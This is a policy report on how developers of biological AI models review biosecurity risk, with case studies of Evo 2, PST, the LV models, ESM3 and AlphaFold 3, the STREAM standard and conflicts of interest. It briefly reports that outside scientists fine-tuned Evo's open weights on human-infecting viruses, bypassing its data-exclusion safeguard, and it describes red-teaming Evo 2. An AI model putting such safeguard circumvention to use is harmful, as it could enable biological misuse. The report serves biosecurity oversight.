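# Independence and Standards in Developers' Own Risk Reviews of Biological AI Models

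## What a developer's own risk review is and how often one is published

Biological AI models are machine-learning systems trained largely on biological data, such as DNA, protein sequences or protein structures, rather than ordinary text. Scientists use them to design drugs and vaccines, engineer enzymes and anticipate how viruses will evolve. Some of these models could also help someone make a pathogen more dangerous. Hanke, Rath and colleagues (2026) report in *Dual-use artificial intelligence and biology* that no binding rule or standardised framework for reducing that risk exists in universities or companies. Developers who check their models before release therefore mostly do so through self-review, in which they choose the questions, run or commission the tests, and decide whether and how to act on the results.

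### Biological AI models and dual use

ProteinMPNN takes the three-dimensional backbone of a protein and proposes amino-acid sequences likely to fold into it. Evo, a genome model from the Arc Institute, was trained on DNA and can propose new DNA sequences. In 2024 its attempts at bacterial genomes were still a "blurry image", in the words of its developers, quoted in *AI and biosecurity* (Bloomfield, Pannu and colleagues, 2024). EVEscape predicts which mutations would let a virus escape its host's immune response.

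The difficulty is clearest with EVEscape. Its list of likely escape mutations could help vaccine makers anticipate how a virus might change, but it could also help someone defeat the vaccine. Biologists call this dual-use research, meaning legitimate research whose results could also cause harm. Protein design has the same problem. Hanke and colleagues point out that a model able to design antibodies against an influenza protein could also improve the fit between a viral protein and the human receptor it attaches to.

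Curtis, Johnson and colleagues (2024) stress that a design on a screen harms nobody until someone makes it. They do so in *Response to NIST Request for Information (RFI) on Safety Considerations*, submitted to a US standards agency on behalf of researchers in Rosetta Commons, a consortium of protein-design laboratories. Even Hanke and colleagues, who want more oversight, think most biological models pose no substantial risk. The worry is about a minority with a capability of concern, an ability that could enable large-scale biological harm. Such models are not rare among the most advanced tools. RAND and the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, two policy research organisations, rated 57 of these tools and put 13 in the highest band of concern, according to RAND's *Risk Index Observatory (RIO) for AI Biological Tools*.

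Large language models, the systems behind chatbots, are a poor template for a biological model's risk review. Their developers can test whether a model refuses dangerous requests, because the wording of a request often reveals its purpose. Curtis and colleagues explain that an amino acid sequence does not show what the user wants it for, and that a structure-prediction model that withheld some structures would be failing at its task. The developer of a biological model therefore has to assess what the model can do and for whom that would make a difference.

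### The five steps of a self-review

Suppose a university group has trained a model that predicts how well variants of a virus will infect human cells, and wants to publish it. A full self-review would have five steps.

1. Choose the scope. The group settles which viruses and which kinds of misuse to consider, and whether to count what other people could do by retraining the model.
2. Test. The group may run a risk evaluation, which is a test of whether the model can perform a task relevant to misuse. Here it might measure how accurate the predictions are for viruses that infect humans.
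3. Consult reviewers. The group can ask colleagues, biosecurity specialists or an independent evaluator, an outside organisation that tests a model or checks the developer's claims about it. The group also decides what to show them.
4. Decide. The group can release the model, withhold it or add safeguards, which are measures meant to reduce misuse. Managed access, for instance, gives the model only to users whose identity and purpose someone has checked. Release with open weights puts the trained parameters up for download, and nobody can recall them afterwards.
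5. Disclose. The group reports as much of all this as it likes, in the paper, in an appendix or nowhere.

Data exclusion, a common safeguard, means leaving selected sequences out of the training data. This has to be done before training, so a group that first considers misuse when it publishes a model would have to retrain it to use this safeguard.

A risk assessment is a documented process for judging, before release, how people could misuse a model, either by threat modelling or by consulting experts. It need not include a test, since a developer can interview ten virologists without running the model. Running a benchmark on viral proteins is not a risk assessment if nobody is asked what the score implies.

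The first of two defects in self-review is its lack of independence. At each step the group answers to itself, and the people who judge the risk also gain from the release. Bloomfield and colleagues cite academic pressure to publish quickly as one reason voluntary assessment will not suffice. Self-interest can also lead developers to restrict access. When Curtis and colleagues surveyed protein-design researchers in November 2024, most of those who answered the question doubted the safety reasons developers had given for restricting access to their tools, and some suspected a commercial motive.

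The other defect is a lack of standardisation, which would remain even if every developer were disinterested. Two honest groups with near-identical models could choose different viruses, tests and cut-offs, and one might release its model while the other withheld it. In December 2024, Curtis and colleagues knew of no common method for evaluating biological models. They also knew of no developer that had worked to a risk threshold, which is a level of capability or risk, stated in advance, at which the developer must add safeguards, restrict access or withhold the model.

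Developers' own reviews lack both independence and agreed standards, and fixing one problem does not fix the other. Without an agreed method, an outside reviewer only replaces the developer's private judgement with their own. An agreed test is less useful if the developer runs it, chooses which results to publish and decides what follows from them. Bloomfield and colleagues add that model developers lack expertise in biosecurity, which would weaken a review under any arrangement. Many developers would dispute that. A majority of the survey's respondents felt confident that they could evaluate the risks of their own work, though the survey could not measure whether they were right.

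### How many developers publish a review

The most extensive count comes from a 2026 database by Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI development. The funder Sentinel Bio commissioned it. Epoch AI's staff looked for models released since about September 2024 in nine categories, from protein engineering to AI agents that carry out biological research. They searched Semantic Scholar, OpenAlex and the preprint server ChemRxiv by keyword and concept, and found roughly 34,000 candidate papers. Language models screened these, first by title and abstract and then by full text. Another language model, Gemini 3.0 Flash, extracted the details of each AI system from the remaining papers, including any reported review or safeguard. The database lists 1,196 models. Staff annotated by hand the 72 they classed as "notable", for reasons such as heavy citation or a prominent developer. They used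 AI assistance for the other 1,124, but manually checked every entry with a reported safeguard.

Epoch AI instructed the extracting model to count a risk assessment if the paper describes formal threat modelling, a documented risk analysis or expert consultation before the decision to release. A statement that the benefits outweigh the risks does not count, and an ordinary accuracy benchmark does not count as a risk evaluation.

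By that standard, 2.5% of the models have a documented risk assessment, 2.3% have a risk evaluation, and 3% have at least one of the two. The database also includes frontier language models, the most capable general-purpose systems, such as GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.6, for which both practices are now standard. These systems make up 60% of the models with an assessment and 68% of those with an evaluation, so the overall shares overstate how common the practices are among the other models. The percentages correspond to the following approximate numbers of models.

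| Documented practice | Share of all 1,196 | Models | Frontier language models | All others |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Risk assessment | 2.5% | 30 | 18 | 12 |
| Risk evaluation | 2.3% | 28 | 19 | 9 |
| Any safeguard | 3.2% | 38 | 21 | 17 |

About 12 of some 1,170 models, or one in a hundred, therefore have a published risk assessment and are not frontier language models. Probably fewer than 12 are biological AI models in the strict sense, because the group includes research agents, which are programs that connect a language model to biological tools or literature. Epoch AI names two examples from outside the frontier group, Google's AI Co-Scientist, which is a research agent, and Evo 2, the Arc Institute's successor to Evo.

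The table also shows why two safeguard figures circulate. The 3.2% covers every model in the database. Without the frontier language models, 95% of which have safeguards, the share falls to 1.4%, which matches the "fewer than 1.5%" that Hanke and colleagues cite. Of the roughly 17 models that make up this 1.4%, about 11 had safety techniques applied after training and about six had their training data filtered. Epoch AI did not assess whether any of these measures work, and it warns that fine-tuning, or further training on a small specialised dataset, can restore a capability that data filtering removed. *Announcing expanded biology AI coverage* (Villalobos and Atanasov, 2025) describes an earlier Epoch AI dataset of more than 360 models, fewer than 3% of which had safeguards. That dataset gave priority to recent models at the frontier of the field, so the difference between its figure and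 the 3.2% does not show a trend.

The count may miss some reviews. A company may review a model thoroughly and publish nothing, and Epoch AI says it has limited insight into what biotech and pharmaceutical firms build in-house. Developers also publish reviews outside the paper. For example, Google DeepMind described its biosecurity work on AlphaFold 3, a model that predicts protein structures and interactions, in a separate document. AlphaFold 3 came out too early to be in the database, but software that extracts text from a paper's PDF would miss a document like this. The manual check of safeguard entries catches false alarms but not omissions, because nobody rechecked the papers in which the software had found nothing. Epoch AI also excluded about 165 papers because it would have had to buy them individually.

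Most of these gaps probably make the documented count too low, but nobody has measured by how much. Even if the true number of assessments outside the frontier group were five times the documented number, only about 5% of those models would have one. Outsiders also cannot check an unpublished review, so the documented figure is the relevant one for accountability.

Protein engineering and small-molecule design models make up nearly half of the database, and many of them may have little worth reviewing, so the 1% share does not measure negligence. A more useful measure would be the share of models with a capability of concern that were reviewed. Outsiders cannot calculate this from the public copy of the database, because Epoch AI has redacted the safeguard data and asks researchers with a legitimate interest to request it.

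### Who builds the models and how they release them

Universities produce the vast majority of the models in Epoch AI's database, followed by research institutes and then corporations, though the organisation data cover only about 72% of entries. Frontier language models, by contrast, come mainly from well-funded companies. This difference partly explains the gap in the table, since evaluations and safeguards require money and staff time, which Hanke and colleagues note are harder for academic developers to spare. Corporations are far more prominent among the 72 notable models, so the typical developer of an influential model is a different sort of organisation from the typical developer overall.

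Most developers share at least part of their work. About 58% of the models come with open code for running them, 46% with their training data, 28% with training code and 23% with open weights. Only 3.8% are available solely through an interface that the developer controls and could later shut off. For models with open weights, the fourth step of a self-review happens only once and cannot be undone.

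Open release also means that a review covers only the version the developer released. About one in five models in the database (253) is a fine-tuned version of an existing one, and 58 of these build on the ESM-2 family of protein models. Evo's developers had excluded viruses that infect eukaryotes, which include humans, from its training data. Bloomfield and colleagues report that within weeks of the release, other scientists had fine-tuned the published weights on viruses that infect humans. These viruses belonged to a benign family, but the fine-tuning bypassed the developers' safeguard.

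### The 2024 protein design commitments

Protein designers have made the most prominent collective promise to review their own models. It grew out of a summit that the University of Washington's Institute for Protein Design convened in October 2023, according to UW Medicine's *Protein designers join call for responsible AI development*. In March 2024, Rosetta Commons' *A global commitment to the responsible development of AI tools* (2024) reported 154 signatories from 28 countries. No Google DeepMind researchers were among the early signers, GeekWire reported, but two had joined by April 2025, when there were 186 signatories.

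*Community Values, Guiding Principles, and Commitments for the Responsible Development of AI* (2024) commits its signatories to "continuously evaluate the capabilities of our protein design software" and to seek to mitigate "all meaningful" risks. It lists testing before release as one possible way to do this, and signatories are free to choose the ways that suit them. They also accept a duty to assess and mitigate risks before sharing software widely, but this is a guiding principle rather than one of the numbered commitments. The commitment on evaluation is therefore looser than Bloomfield and colleagues suggest when they describe the signatories as committed to evaluating models for dangerous capabilities before release. Other commitments cover better evaluation methods, regular secure meetings to review risks, and communication of the benefits and risks of research, which signatories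 could do partly through a disclosure when they release new software.

The signatories did not specify who should evaluate a model, what makes a risk "meaningful" or what result should stop a release. They set up no body to check compliance and no penalty for ignoring the promise. They also signed as individuals, and UW Medicine notes that a signature does not imply endorsement by the signer's institution. The closest provision to enforcement is a commitment to report research practices that raise concern, but the examples given are an intent to cause harm and a failure to obey the law, neither of which describes a colleague who skips an evaluation.

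There is little evidence on whether the promise changed behaviour. Curtis and colleagues ran their survey eight months after the launch and asked respondents how they had conducted biosecurity evaluations in their work. Some had checked individual designed proteins for toxicity or possible immune reactions, but none described assessing a model. The survey had about 54 respondents, many of whom probably use design tools rather than build them, so it provides little evidence about the signatories themselves. The signatories had promised to evaluate their software before there was an agreed way to do so. Members of the initiative have since called for an interdisciplinary effort to develop review processes for use before and after a model is built, according to Hanke and colleagues.

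## What published reviews reveal about their methods and reviewers

Developers who publish a biosecurity review have each had to improvise their own process because there is no agreed one. Hanke and colleagues call the resulting safeguards ad hoc and say that outsiders generally haven't tested whether they work.

Five examples show how much practice varies. Three are Evo 2, AlphaFold 3 and ESM3, a model that designs proteins. The other two come from university groups that study viruses: Protein Set Transformer (PST), developed mainly at the University of Wisconsin–Madison, and the related models LV-3C and LV-5B, from the universities of Hawaiʻi and Delaware. Evo 2's developers left data out and tested the effect. PST's developers counted the human viruses in their training data and asked three experts for an opinion. The LV developers wrote one paragraph about why the models' design makes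 them hard to misuse.

### Evo 2

The Arc Institute released Evo 2 in February 2025, about a year before *Nature* published the paper. Arc's scientists used the model to write genomes for new versions of a bacteriophage, a virus that infects only bacteria, and 16 of the 285 designs they tested could propagate. The phage has 11 genes, but some viruses that infect humans also have small genomes, so the developers had to consider whether the model could help design those too.

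Arc Institute's *Evo 2* (2026), an article marking the model's journal publication, describes how the developers excluded viruses that infect eukaryotes from the training data, as they had for the original Evo. They found that the exclusion made the model worse at modelling the sequences of human viruses and at making predictions about them. They also red-teamed the model, deliberately trying to make it produce harmful output. The sequences it generated for proteins from pathogenic viruses were "effectively random".

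Measuring the effect of the exclusion was the most useful part of this work because it gave Arc evidence that the filter had weakened a capability. A developer who filters data without measuring the effect is only assuming that the filter has removed a capability.

The red-teaming result is harder to interpret because Arc's article does not say which viral proteins the testers tried, how many attempts they made, or how closely a generated protein had to resemble a real one to count as a failure. Arc concludes that a phage designed with Evo 2 would be very unlikely to harm human cells. That addresses the concern about accidents in phage research, but someone who wanted to modify a human virus would not start from a phage. The model's weak predictions on human viruses are more relevant to deliberate misuse. Both results apply to the model as Arc released it, and later users can partly restore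 a capability that a developer has excluded. Arc expects more capable future versions to need further safety work.

Two of the Evo 2 paper's 62 authors have a visible connection to the project's work on risk. Jaspreet Pannu is a biosecurity researcher who also co-wrote the articles by Hanke and colleagues and by Bloomfield and colleagues, both of which argue for more oversight of biological models. Tina Hernandez-Boussard, a professor at Stanford University, and her laboratory helped the team develop and deploy Evo 2 responsibly, according to Arc Institute's release announcement, *AI can now model and design the genetic code*.

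The involvement of these co-authors suggests that the developers had access to relevant expertise, which many groups lack, but it does not show who reviewed what. An author might have designed the red-teaming, commented on a draft or advised on which viruses to exclude, and the author list would look the same in each case. Even a contribution statement that credited someone with "biosecurity" would not show whether that person saw the results before the release or could have stopped the release. Co-authors also share the credit for the model, so they are not outside reviewers.

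### ESM3 and AlphaFold 3

*Protein Set Transformer* (Martin, Gitter and Anantharaman, 2025), the paper that introduced PST, cites ESM3 and AlphaFold 3 as precedents for taking biosecurity seriously. ESM3's developers removed sequences of viruses and select agents from the training data of ESM3-open, the version they released for download. Select agents are pathogens and toxins that the US government regulates because of the threat they pose. The filtering noticeably lowered the model's scores on virus-related benchmarks, much as filtering did for Evo 2.

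Google DeepMind instead restricted the use of AlphaFold 3. Its public web server does not predict the structures of certain viral proteins. The block is selective, and Martin and colleagues used the server to model probable shell proteins from viruses in their test data. The developer can tighten a server restriction when a new concern emerges, but the restriction only affects people who use the server.

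Either type of safeguard reveals little about the review that produced it. A list of blocked proteins could follow from months of testing or from one meeting. To judge whether the list is too short, an outsider would need to know what the developer tested and what level of performance it found worrying.

### Two verdicts of low risk

PST converts viral genomes into embeddings, which are lists of numbers arranged so that similar items have similar numbers. An existing protein model, ESM-2, first produces an embedding for each protein in the genome. PST adjusts these based on nearby proteins, then combines them into a single embedding for the genome. Scientists can use the result to classify an unfamiliar virus or work out what an unknown protein does.

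Martin and colleagues trained PST on 103,589 viral genomes and judged it to have "a low biosecurity risk, in particular with respect to human pandemics". Their reasons were that only 0.2% of the training viruses infect humans, and that the model represents nothing smaller than a whole protein, so working backwards from its output to a new viral genome would be difficult.

PST's developers consulted three outside experts before releasing its code and weights, and all three supported the release. Two saw no greater threat from PST than from ESM-2. The third had no general concerns but acknowledged there could be unforeseen issues. This consultation counts as a risk assessment under Epoch AI's definition, which puts PST among the small minority of biological models that have one.

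The choice of experts is a weakness. Martin and colleagues describe the three as specialists in biological machine learning and data science, who are well placed to judge what the model can do. But the question was whether someone could use it to cause harm, and the paper does not describe any of them as a virologist or a biosecurity specialist. It also omits their names, their employers, any connection they had with the developers and what material they saw. Two of them assessed PST only relative to ESM-2. That comparison is reassuring if ESM-2 is itself acceptable to release, which Martin and colleagues assume.

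The risk review of the LV models is shorter. In *Extending protein language models to a viral genomic scale*, Dejean, Ferrell and colleagues (2026) describe models that can process all the proteins of a viral genome together, up to 61,000 amino acids for LV-3C. Their data came from 14,436 complete genomes in a public virus database, which they acknowledge include human pathogens. They nevertheless conclude that the models pose "substantially lower biosecurity risk compared to generative genomic models such as Evo" because the LV models produce embeddings for analysis and do not generate new sequences.

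The table below compares Arc's article on Evo 2 with the biosecurity passages in the papers on PST and the LV models. "Not done" means the developers' account shows they did not take the step. "Not stated" means they do not address the point there, so they may have taken the step without reporting it.

| | Evo 2 | PST | LV-3C and LV-5B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data excluded | Viruses that infect eukaryotes | Not done (human viruses kept) | Not done (human pathogens kept) |
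| Ability relevant to misuse tested | Modelling of human viruses and predictions about them; generation of pathogenic viral proteins | Not stated | Not stated |
| Reviewers | Not stated, though two authors have relevant roles | Three outside experts, unnamed | Not stated |
| Threshold set beforehand | Not stated | Not stated | Not stated |
| Disagreement | Not stated | All three experts supported release, one with a reservation | Not stated |
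| Who decided on release | Not stated | Not stated | Not stated |

Evo 2 has the best evidence about the model, and PST has the best record of what reviewers thought. None of the three accounts gives a risk threshold or identifies who made the decision. Readers can therefore learn that the developers found the risk acceptable, but not what level of risk they would have rejected.

### Few human viruses in the training data

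The first reason for PST's low rating has some support. Hanke and colleagues note that models become less capable as tasks get further from their training data, and the results for Evo 2 and ESM3 fit that pattern. A model trained almost entirely on viruses that infect bacteria will probably know less about human viruses than one trained mainly on human viruses.

A percentage is a poor measure of this, however. In a set of 103,589 genomes, 0.2% is about 200. Four of them are on a US government list of bioterrorism agents and belong to the family that includes Ebola and Marburg viruses, and a US surveillance system for respiratory and intestinal viruses tracks ten more. Adding another 100,000 phage genomes would have roughly halved the share of human viruses without removing any. Much of the training set also comes from environmental samples, especially from the sea, and the count leaves out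 any virus whose host is unknown. Few of those viruses are likely to infect people, but the true share could be somewhat higher than 0.2%.

A more serious problem is that PST also draws on protein data from outside those genomes. Its input comes from ESM-2, whose developers trained it on UniRef50, a general protein database that contains viral proteins. The 0.2% leaves out whatever ESM-2 learned about human viruses, which is also available to PST.

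Martin and colleagues say that the small number of human viruses "likely minimizes their influence" on the embeddings. They could have checked this, for example by using existing data on human viruses to compare predictions based on PST's embeddings with predictions based on ESM-2's alone. Finding no improvement with PST would support the two experts who rated it no more dangerous than ESM-2, while finding a large improvement would make the small share of human viruses irrelevant. Arc made a comparable check on Evo 2, so such a test is within the field's current practice.

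Dejean and colleagues cannot offer this defence, since they kept human pathogens in their data and do not say in their biosecurity paragraph what share these make up. This also undermines their comparison with Evo. They base their verdict on the ability to write sequences, and the LV models look safer by that measure because, unlike Evo, they are not designed to do it. But the LV models look less safe when judged by their data, because Evo's developers removed the viruses that infect humans.

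### Embeddings instead of sequences

The other defence is that a model whose output is numbers cannot design a virus. This is literally true of PST. Training rewards the model for placing related genomes close together, and its output is a weighted average of protein embeddings. No step generates a protein or gene sequence.

It is less clearly true for the LV models. Dejean and colleagues trained them to predict individual hidden amino acids from the surrounding sequence. The models can therefore estimate which amino acid fits best at a given position in a viral protein, and better predictions of this sort are one of the paper's main results. Dejean and colleagues argue that filling in single positions is different from writing a complete sequence from beginning to end. That is a real limitation, but ESM3 also learned by filling in hidden positions and can generate whole proteins, so the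 training method alone does not show that the LV models cannot. Dejean and colleagues say the design substantially limits the models' usefulness for generating new proteins or genomes, not that it rules this out.

A larger objection to both projects is that many of the abilities that worry biosecurity researchers are predictions, which do not require the model to write anything. EVEScape, for example, only ranks mutations, but it is still a dual-use model. Hanke and colleagues report that in one expert ranking of dangerous capabilities, predicting immune escape and host range (the set of species a virus can infect) were among the most concerning.

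PST's developers used its embeddings in a host prediction system, which matches viruses to the organisms they infect. They trained the system on 3,628 viruses, tested it on 1,636 others, and report that PST substantially improved on existing tools. All of these viruses infect bacteria or archaea, another group of single-celled organisms. Predicting which bacterium a natural virus infects is very different from predicting whether a mutated animal virus could infect people, so the experiment is not evidence that PST has a capability of concern. It does show that embeddings can support the general type of prediction that experts worry about, so "the model only produces embeddings" is not sufficient grounds for a low rating.

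PST's low rating is plausible, though nobody has tested it, because the model cannot write sequences and its predictions probably work best for viruses that do not infect humans. These two reasons are stronger together than separately. Only the argument about model design applies to the LV models, and it is weaker there because they do predict amino acids. Dejean and colleagues also report that their models distinguished species of RNA viruses, which include influenza and the coronaviruses, better than earlier models did. Sorting viruses into species mostly helps surveillance, but the result suggests that the models perform well on a group that biosecurity reviewers would want to examine.

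### The STREAM reporting standard

Developers of large language models also leave gaps in what they report. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues, 2025) proposes a standard for reporting tests of chemical and biological capabilities. In one of its examples, OpenAI rewrote multiple-choice questions about laboratory protocols as open-ended questions for its o3 model. The change made the test harder and more realistic, but outsiders cannot interpret the scores unless the developer documents such changes well.

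STREAM has 28 criteria in six groups. They cover the threat a test is meant to address, how the testers built and graded it, how they tried to bring out the model's abilities, how the model performed, how that compares with a human or other baseline, and how the developer interpreted the results. A report receives one point for each criterion it meets and half a point for each it partly meets. McCaslin and colleagues consulted 23 experts from government, companies, universities and civil society. They also tested whether different readers would give similar scores by having five people grade two real reports with a late draft, and then revised the wording.

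The standard grades only the reporting, so a developer could run a bad test on a dangerous model, describe it fully and score well. Readers would at least be able to see that the test was bad.

PST is a good model to apply STREAM to because Martin and colleagues reported more about their reviewers than most developers do. This is somewhat unfair to them, since STREAM covers benchmarks (fixed sets of test questions or tasks) and their case rests on reasoning and expert opinion. But several of STREAM's criteria are useful questions to ask of any review.

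STREAM requires a description of who might misuse the model, what they would do and which ability of the model would help them. Martin and colleagues mention two general dangers, the creation of new pathogenic viruses and the selection of mutations that make a virus more harmful, but do not describe an attacker. They say that any threat would take significant resources to carry out, a requirement that would hinder a well-equipped laboratory much less than an amateur.

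Under STREAM, a developer earns full credit for specifying the scores that would show that a dangerous ability is present or absent, and for saying whether it chose them before the test. In one of STREAM's model answers, a developer states in advance that a score below 60% would be strong evidence that the model lacks expert skill at solving laboratory problems. A higher score would trigger more tests. PST has no equivalent threshold. Martin and colleagues treat 0.2% as a low share of human viruses, but they do not say whether 2% or 10% would have changed their minds.

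The developers trained eight final versions of PST, which differ in size, training method and tuning. The biosecurity passage discusses PST as a single model and does not specify whether the experts considered each version or only the main design.

When human experts grade a test, STREAM calls for a description of the experts, the grading process and how far the experts agreed. Martin and colleagues give the number of experts and their fields, but don't explain how they chose the three or whether each formed a view separately. If the experts discussed the model first, their unanimity is weaker evidence than three independent opinions would be.

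Language model developers usually compare their models with people. When that comparison makes no sense, STREAM allows another baseline if the developer explains it. The comparison with ESM-2 partly meets this requirement, but it consists of two experts' impressions, without any measurement.

STREAM asks developers to describe notable disagreements over what the results mean. PST does this well, reporting both that all three experts supported release and that one of them had a reservation.

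Martin and colleagues could have filled most of these gaps in a paragraph. Similarly, when McCaslin and colleagues wrote sample answers for their own criteria, many of the answers took only a few sentences. Academic biologists are also used to this kind of form. Dejean and colleagues, for example, filed a structured description of their models with DOME, a registry for machine learning in biology. The name stands for its four headings, data, optimisation, model and evaluation, none of which concerns misuse.

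### Where a standard for language models does not fit

Some of STREAM's criteria have no direct equivalent for a biological model. Nine of the 28 concern how testers construct and grade a test, and these are written for models that answer questions. They include whether the items are multiple choice and whether a person or another AI model marks the answers. A typical test of a biological model reports the correlation between the model's predictions and laboratory measurements, such as how well each of several thousand variants of a protein works, so there are no written answers to mark. A biological version of the standard would instead need to cover which measurements the testers used, how reliable these were and whether the training set included similar data.

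The assumed attacker is different too. STREAM's main example involves a small group whose members have at most an undergraduate science degree and about $15,000, and who need advice on laboratory technique. A chatbot might help such people, but they would not be able to interpret an embedding of a viral genome. The people who could exploit a specialised model are more likely to be trained scientists, so a review has to assess how much the model adds to what an expert can already do with other software.

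Comparisons with human performance also become less useful. Nobody can estimate by eye how thousands of different mutations would affect a viral protein, so outperforming people at this task says little about a model's capability. An older public model or a standard statistical method is a better baseline. STREAM allows for such comparisons, and PST's experts were right to choose ESM-2.

STREAM has no separate criterion for data exclusion. Its criteria cover which safety measures were active during a test, which suits a chatbot whose developers can switch its refusals on and off. When developers exclude data as a safeguard, readers need to know in general terms which organisms they left out, how they identified the sequences and how many they missed. For Evo 2 and ESM3-open, this would be among the most important information in the review.

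STREAM also gives credit only for information in the document under assessment. The rule is reasonable for a company that publishes one long report with each model. But biologists often spread the information across a paper, its supplement and a web page, so a developer who disclosed everything could still score badly. This is the easiest mismatch to fix, because a developer could gather the biosecurity information in one appendix.

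### Secrecy and what developers could still publish

Developers have a legitimate reason to withhold some of this, since a detailed account of a dangerous capability could help someone use it. McCaslin and colleagues describe two risks. The information may directly help an attacker, for example by explaining how to complete a difficult stage of making a weapon, or it may draw attention to a possibility that few people had considered. A table of a biological model's accuracy on each human virus would carry both risks, since it would show which viruses the model is most accurate on.

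The argument for withholding results is weaker for models with open weights. Users had downloaded Evo 2 from the code-sharing site GitHub more than 88,000 times by the time of Arc's anniversary article, and any of them with suitable data could test it on human viruses. Withholding the results does not prevent such tests, but it means users have to run them themselves.

The need for secrecy also cannot explain most of what is missing from the three reviews. An attacker would learn nothing useful from knowing who assessed PST and when, or who approved the release of Evo 2. Knowing whether the developers had set a threshold in advance, or whether anyone objected to the release, would not help an attacker either. Some reviewers may prefer to stay anonymous for their own security, but the developer could still report their fields, their type of employer and any connection they have with the project.

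Developers can often publish more sensitive material in a reduced form. For example, they could give an average score across a group of viruses instead of a score for each one. STREAM includes a sample test question about modifying a pathogen, with the pathogen, the trait and the laboratory steps blacked out. It still gives the length of the missing steps and reports that the question is slightly harder than the typical one in the test, so a reader can judge how demanding the test is without learning how to carry out the modification.

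McCaslin and colleagues suggest attestation for details that must stay secret. The developer gives the full information to an independent party, such as a government AI security institute, which contributes a statement to the published report. STREAM does not mark developers down for omissions handled this way. A university group could do something similar on a small scale. For instance, PST's three experts could have signed a short statement of what they had examined, what they had not and what they concluded. Readers would still have to trust the experts, but would know who they were and how much they had seen.

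## How ties between reviewers and developers can bias a review

Martin and colleagues do not say whether any of PST's three experts had worked with them before. This matters because a reviewer with a tie to the developer, meaning a relationship that gives them a stake in the result, has a conflict of interest. Such a reviewer may still judge the model fairly, but readers usually see only the verdict, so they have to work out from the kind of tie which parts of the review it could have influenced.

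### Five kinds of tie

Employment is the most direct tie between a reviewer and a developer. An employer decides how much time a reviewer can spend on the review and which questions are part of the job, so employment mainly affects the review's scope. It can also affect publication, because employees often need permission to publish. Universities have a similar problem when the reviewer is a doctoral student who will need a reference from the principal investigator, the senior scientist who runs the laboratory.

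A reviewer who co-authors the model's paper shares the credit for the model. Few co-authors would rig a test, but test results are often ambiguous, and it is tempting to read an ambiguous score as reassuring when the alternative is to delay one's own paper. Co-authorship is therefore most likely to affect how the reviewer interprets the results and how frankly the paper reports them. Having written earlier papers with the developer is a weaker tie, though it may be why the developer thought of that reviewer.

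Payment can influence the choice of tests, because the developer and reviewer usually agree on the work in advance. A consultant who insists on expensive laboratory experiments may lose the contract to one who offers a literature review. A reviewer who hopes to be hired again also has a reason to interpret the results in the developer's favor.

Shared funding is harder to spot because no money passes between the reviewer and the developer. Both may depend on the same grant programme, and a harsh review of one project could make the whole programme look reckless. This is likely to lead to narrow reviews that avoid awkward questions and to a reluctance to publish bad news.

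A reviewer may also depend on the developer for access to its next model, unpublished data or computers. Such a reviewer can run only the tests the developer allows, and may lose access by publishing an unwelcome result. Releasing a model with open weights removes most of this dependence. Once Evo 2's weights were public, for example, reviewers could test the model without Arc's cooperation. The dependence is strongest before release, when a review can do the most good, and it continues afterward for models that people can use only through the developer's server.

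### Incentives to avoid or rush a review

Bias can arise before there is a reviewer. Hanke and colleagues warn that conflicts of interest could lead the people responsible for a review to avoid holding one, or to overstate the model's benefits if they do. Companies might put commercial interests ahead of a review that delays a model or diverts staff. In universities, their proposed review would begin with principal investigators flagging their own models, but investigators could fail to do so if they expected a review to use up their resources or put future funding at risk.

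The investigator's incentive may be the more troublesome of the two. A laboratory that flags its model bears the delay itself, while everyone else shares the benefit of preventing misuse. A failure to flag is also very hard to notice, because it leaves no review document for anyone to criticise, whereas even a biased review would produce one.

Developers who do hold a review may rush it. Hanke and colleagues say that commercial and academic incentives both push developers to publish as soon as possible, which leaves little capacity for safeguards or risk evaluations. Developers may also hurry for unselfish reasons. Brian Hie, who co-led the Evo 2 project, said in an interview for Stanford Report's *Generative AI tool marks a milestone in biology* (2025) that "we felt like we needed to share Evo 2 quickly" because it could help with work on human disease. A reviewer with no stake in the model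 who believed this might also accept fewer tests. Still, the Evo 2 team had measured the effect of its data exclusion by the time it released the model, so haste doesn't always prevent a review.

### Evidence from sponsored medical research

No one appears to have published a measurement of how ties between reviewers and developers affect reviews of biological AI models. A researcher would need verdicts on the same or similar models from reviewers with and without ties. These would be hard to get now because only about a dozen models in Epoch AI's database, excluding frontier language models, have a published risk assessment.

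The nearest large body of evidence concerns drugs and medical devices, whose manufacturers often pay for the studies that test them. Lundh, Lexchin and colleagues (2017) compared the results of manufacturer-sponsored studies with those of studies paid for by others in *Industry sponsorship and research outcome*, a review for Cochrane, which produces systematic reviews of medical evidence. They updated an earlier review by searching medical databases up to 2015 for papers that had already made this kind of comparison. They found 75 papers, which together covered more than 8,000 trials, according to *Epistemic Corruption, the Pharmaceutical Industry, and the Body of Medical Science*.

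Sponsored studies were 1.27 times as likely as independent studies to report that the product worked (95% confidence interval 1.17 to 1.37). At that ratio, if 50 out of 100 independent studies favoured a product, about 64 out of 100 sponsored studies would. The conclusions of sponsored studies were also less likely to agree with their results (ratio 0.83, interval 0.70 to 0.98), but this estimate comes from only six papers.

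The gap between results and conclusions matters especially in self-review, because readers often see only the verdict. If authors can interpret results too favourably even when they publish them in full, they can do so more easily when they publish almost none.

Lundh and colleagues also concluded that the standard checks for risk of bias, such as how a trial assigned patients to treatments, could not explain the difference. A sponsored trial can therefore pass these checks and still favour the sponsor. One possible reason is that companies choose what to compare their drug with, and a weak rival makes it look good. A developer reviewing its own biological model can also choose what to compare it with.

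*Industry Involvement and Transparency in the Most Cited Clinical Trials, 2019-2022* includes later data, separated by type of tie, on 409 trials with at least some industry funding.

| Feature of the trial | Favoured the industry product, with the feature | Favoured it, without the feature |
|---|---|---|
| Industry was the only funder | 92% | 80% |
| At least one author had an industry affiliation | 92% | 79% |
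| Only industry analysts handled the data | 93% | 87% |
| The full protocol was available | 90% | 84% |

The first two differences are unlikely to be due to chance, but the other two could be. Trials funded entirely by industry probably tend to have industry authors too, so the figures cannot show which tie matters more. Trials with available protocols were no less likely to favour the industry product (last row), which is a reason not to rely on transparency alone.

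Sponsors also tend to control the practical work. Lundh, Krogsbøll and Gøtzsche (2012), in *Sponsors' participation in conduct and reporting of industry trials*, examined 69 industry-sponsored trials published in *The Lancet* over two years. Only one trial had academic authors who entered the data without help from the sponsor or a company running the trial under contract. Readers can therefore learn little from academic names on a paper about who handled the evidence, and the same is true of a biosecurity specialist's name on a model paper.

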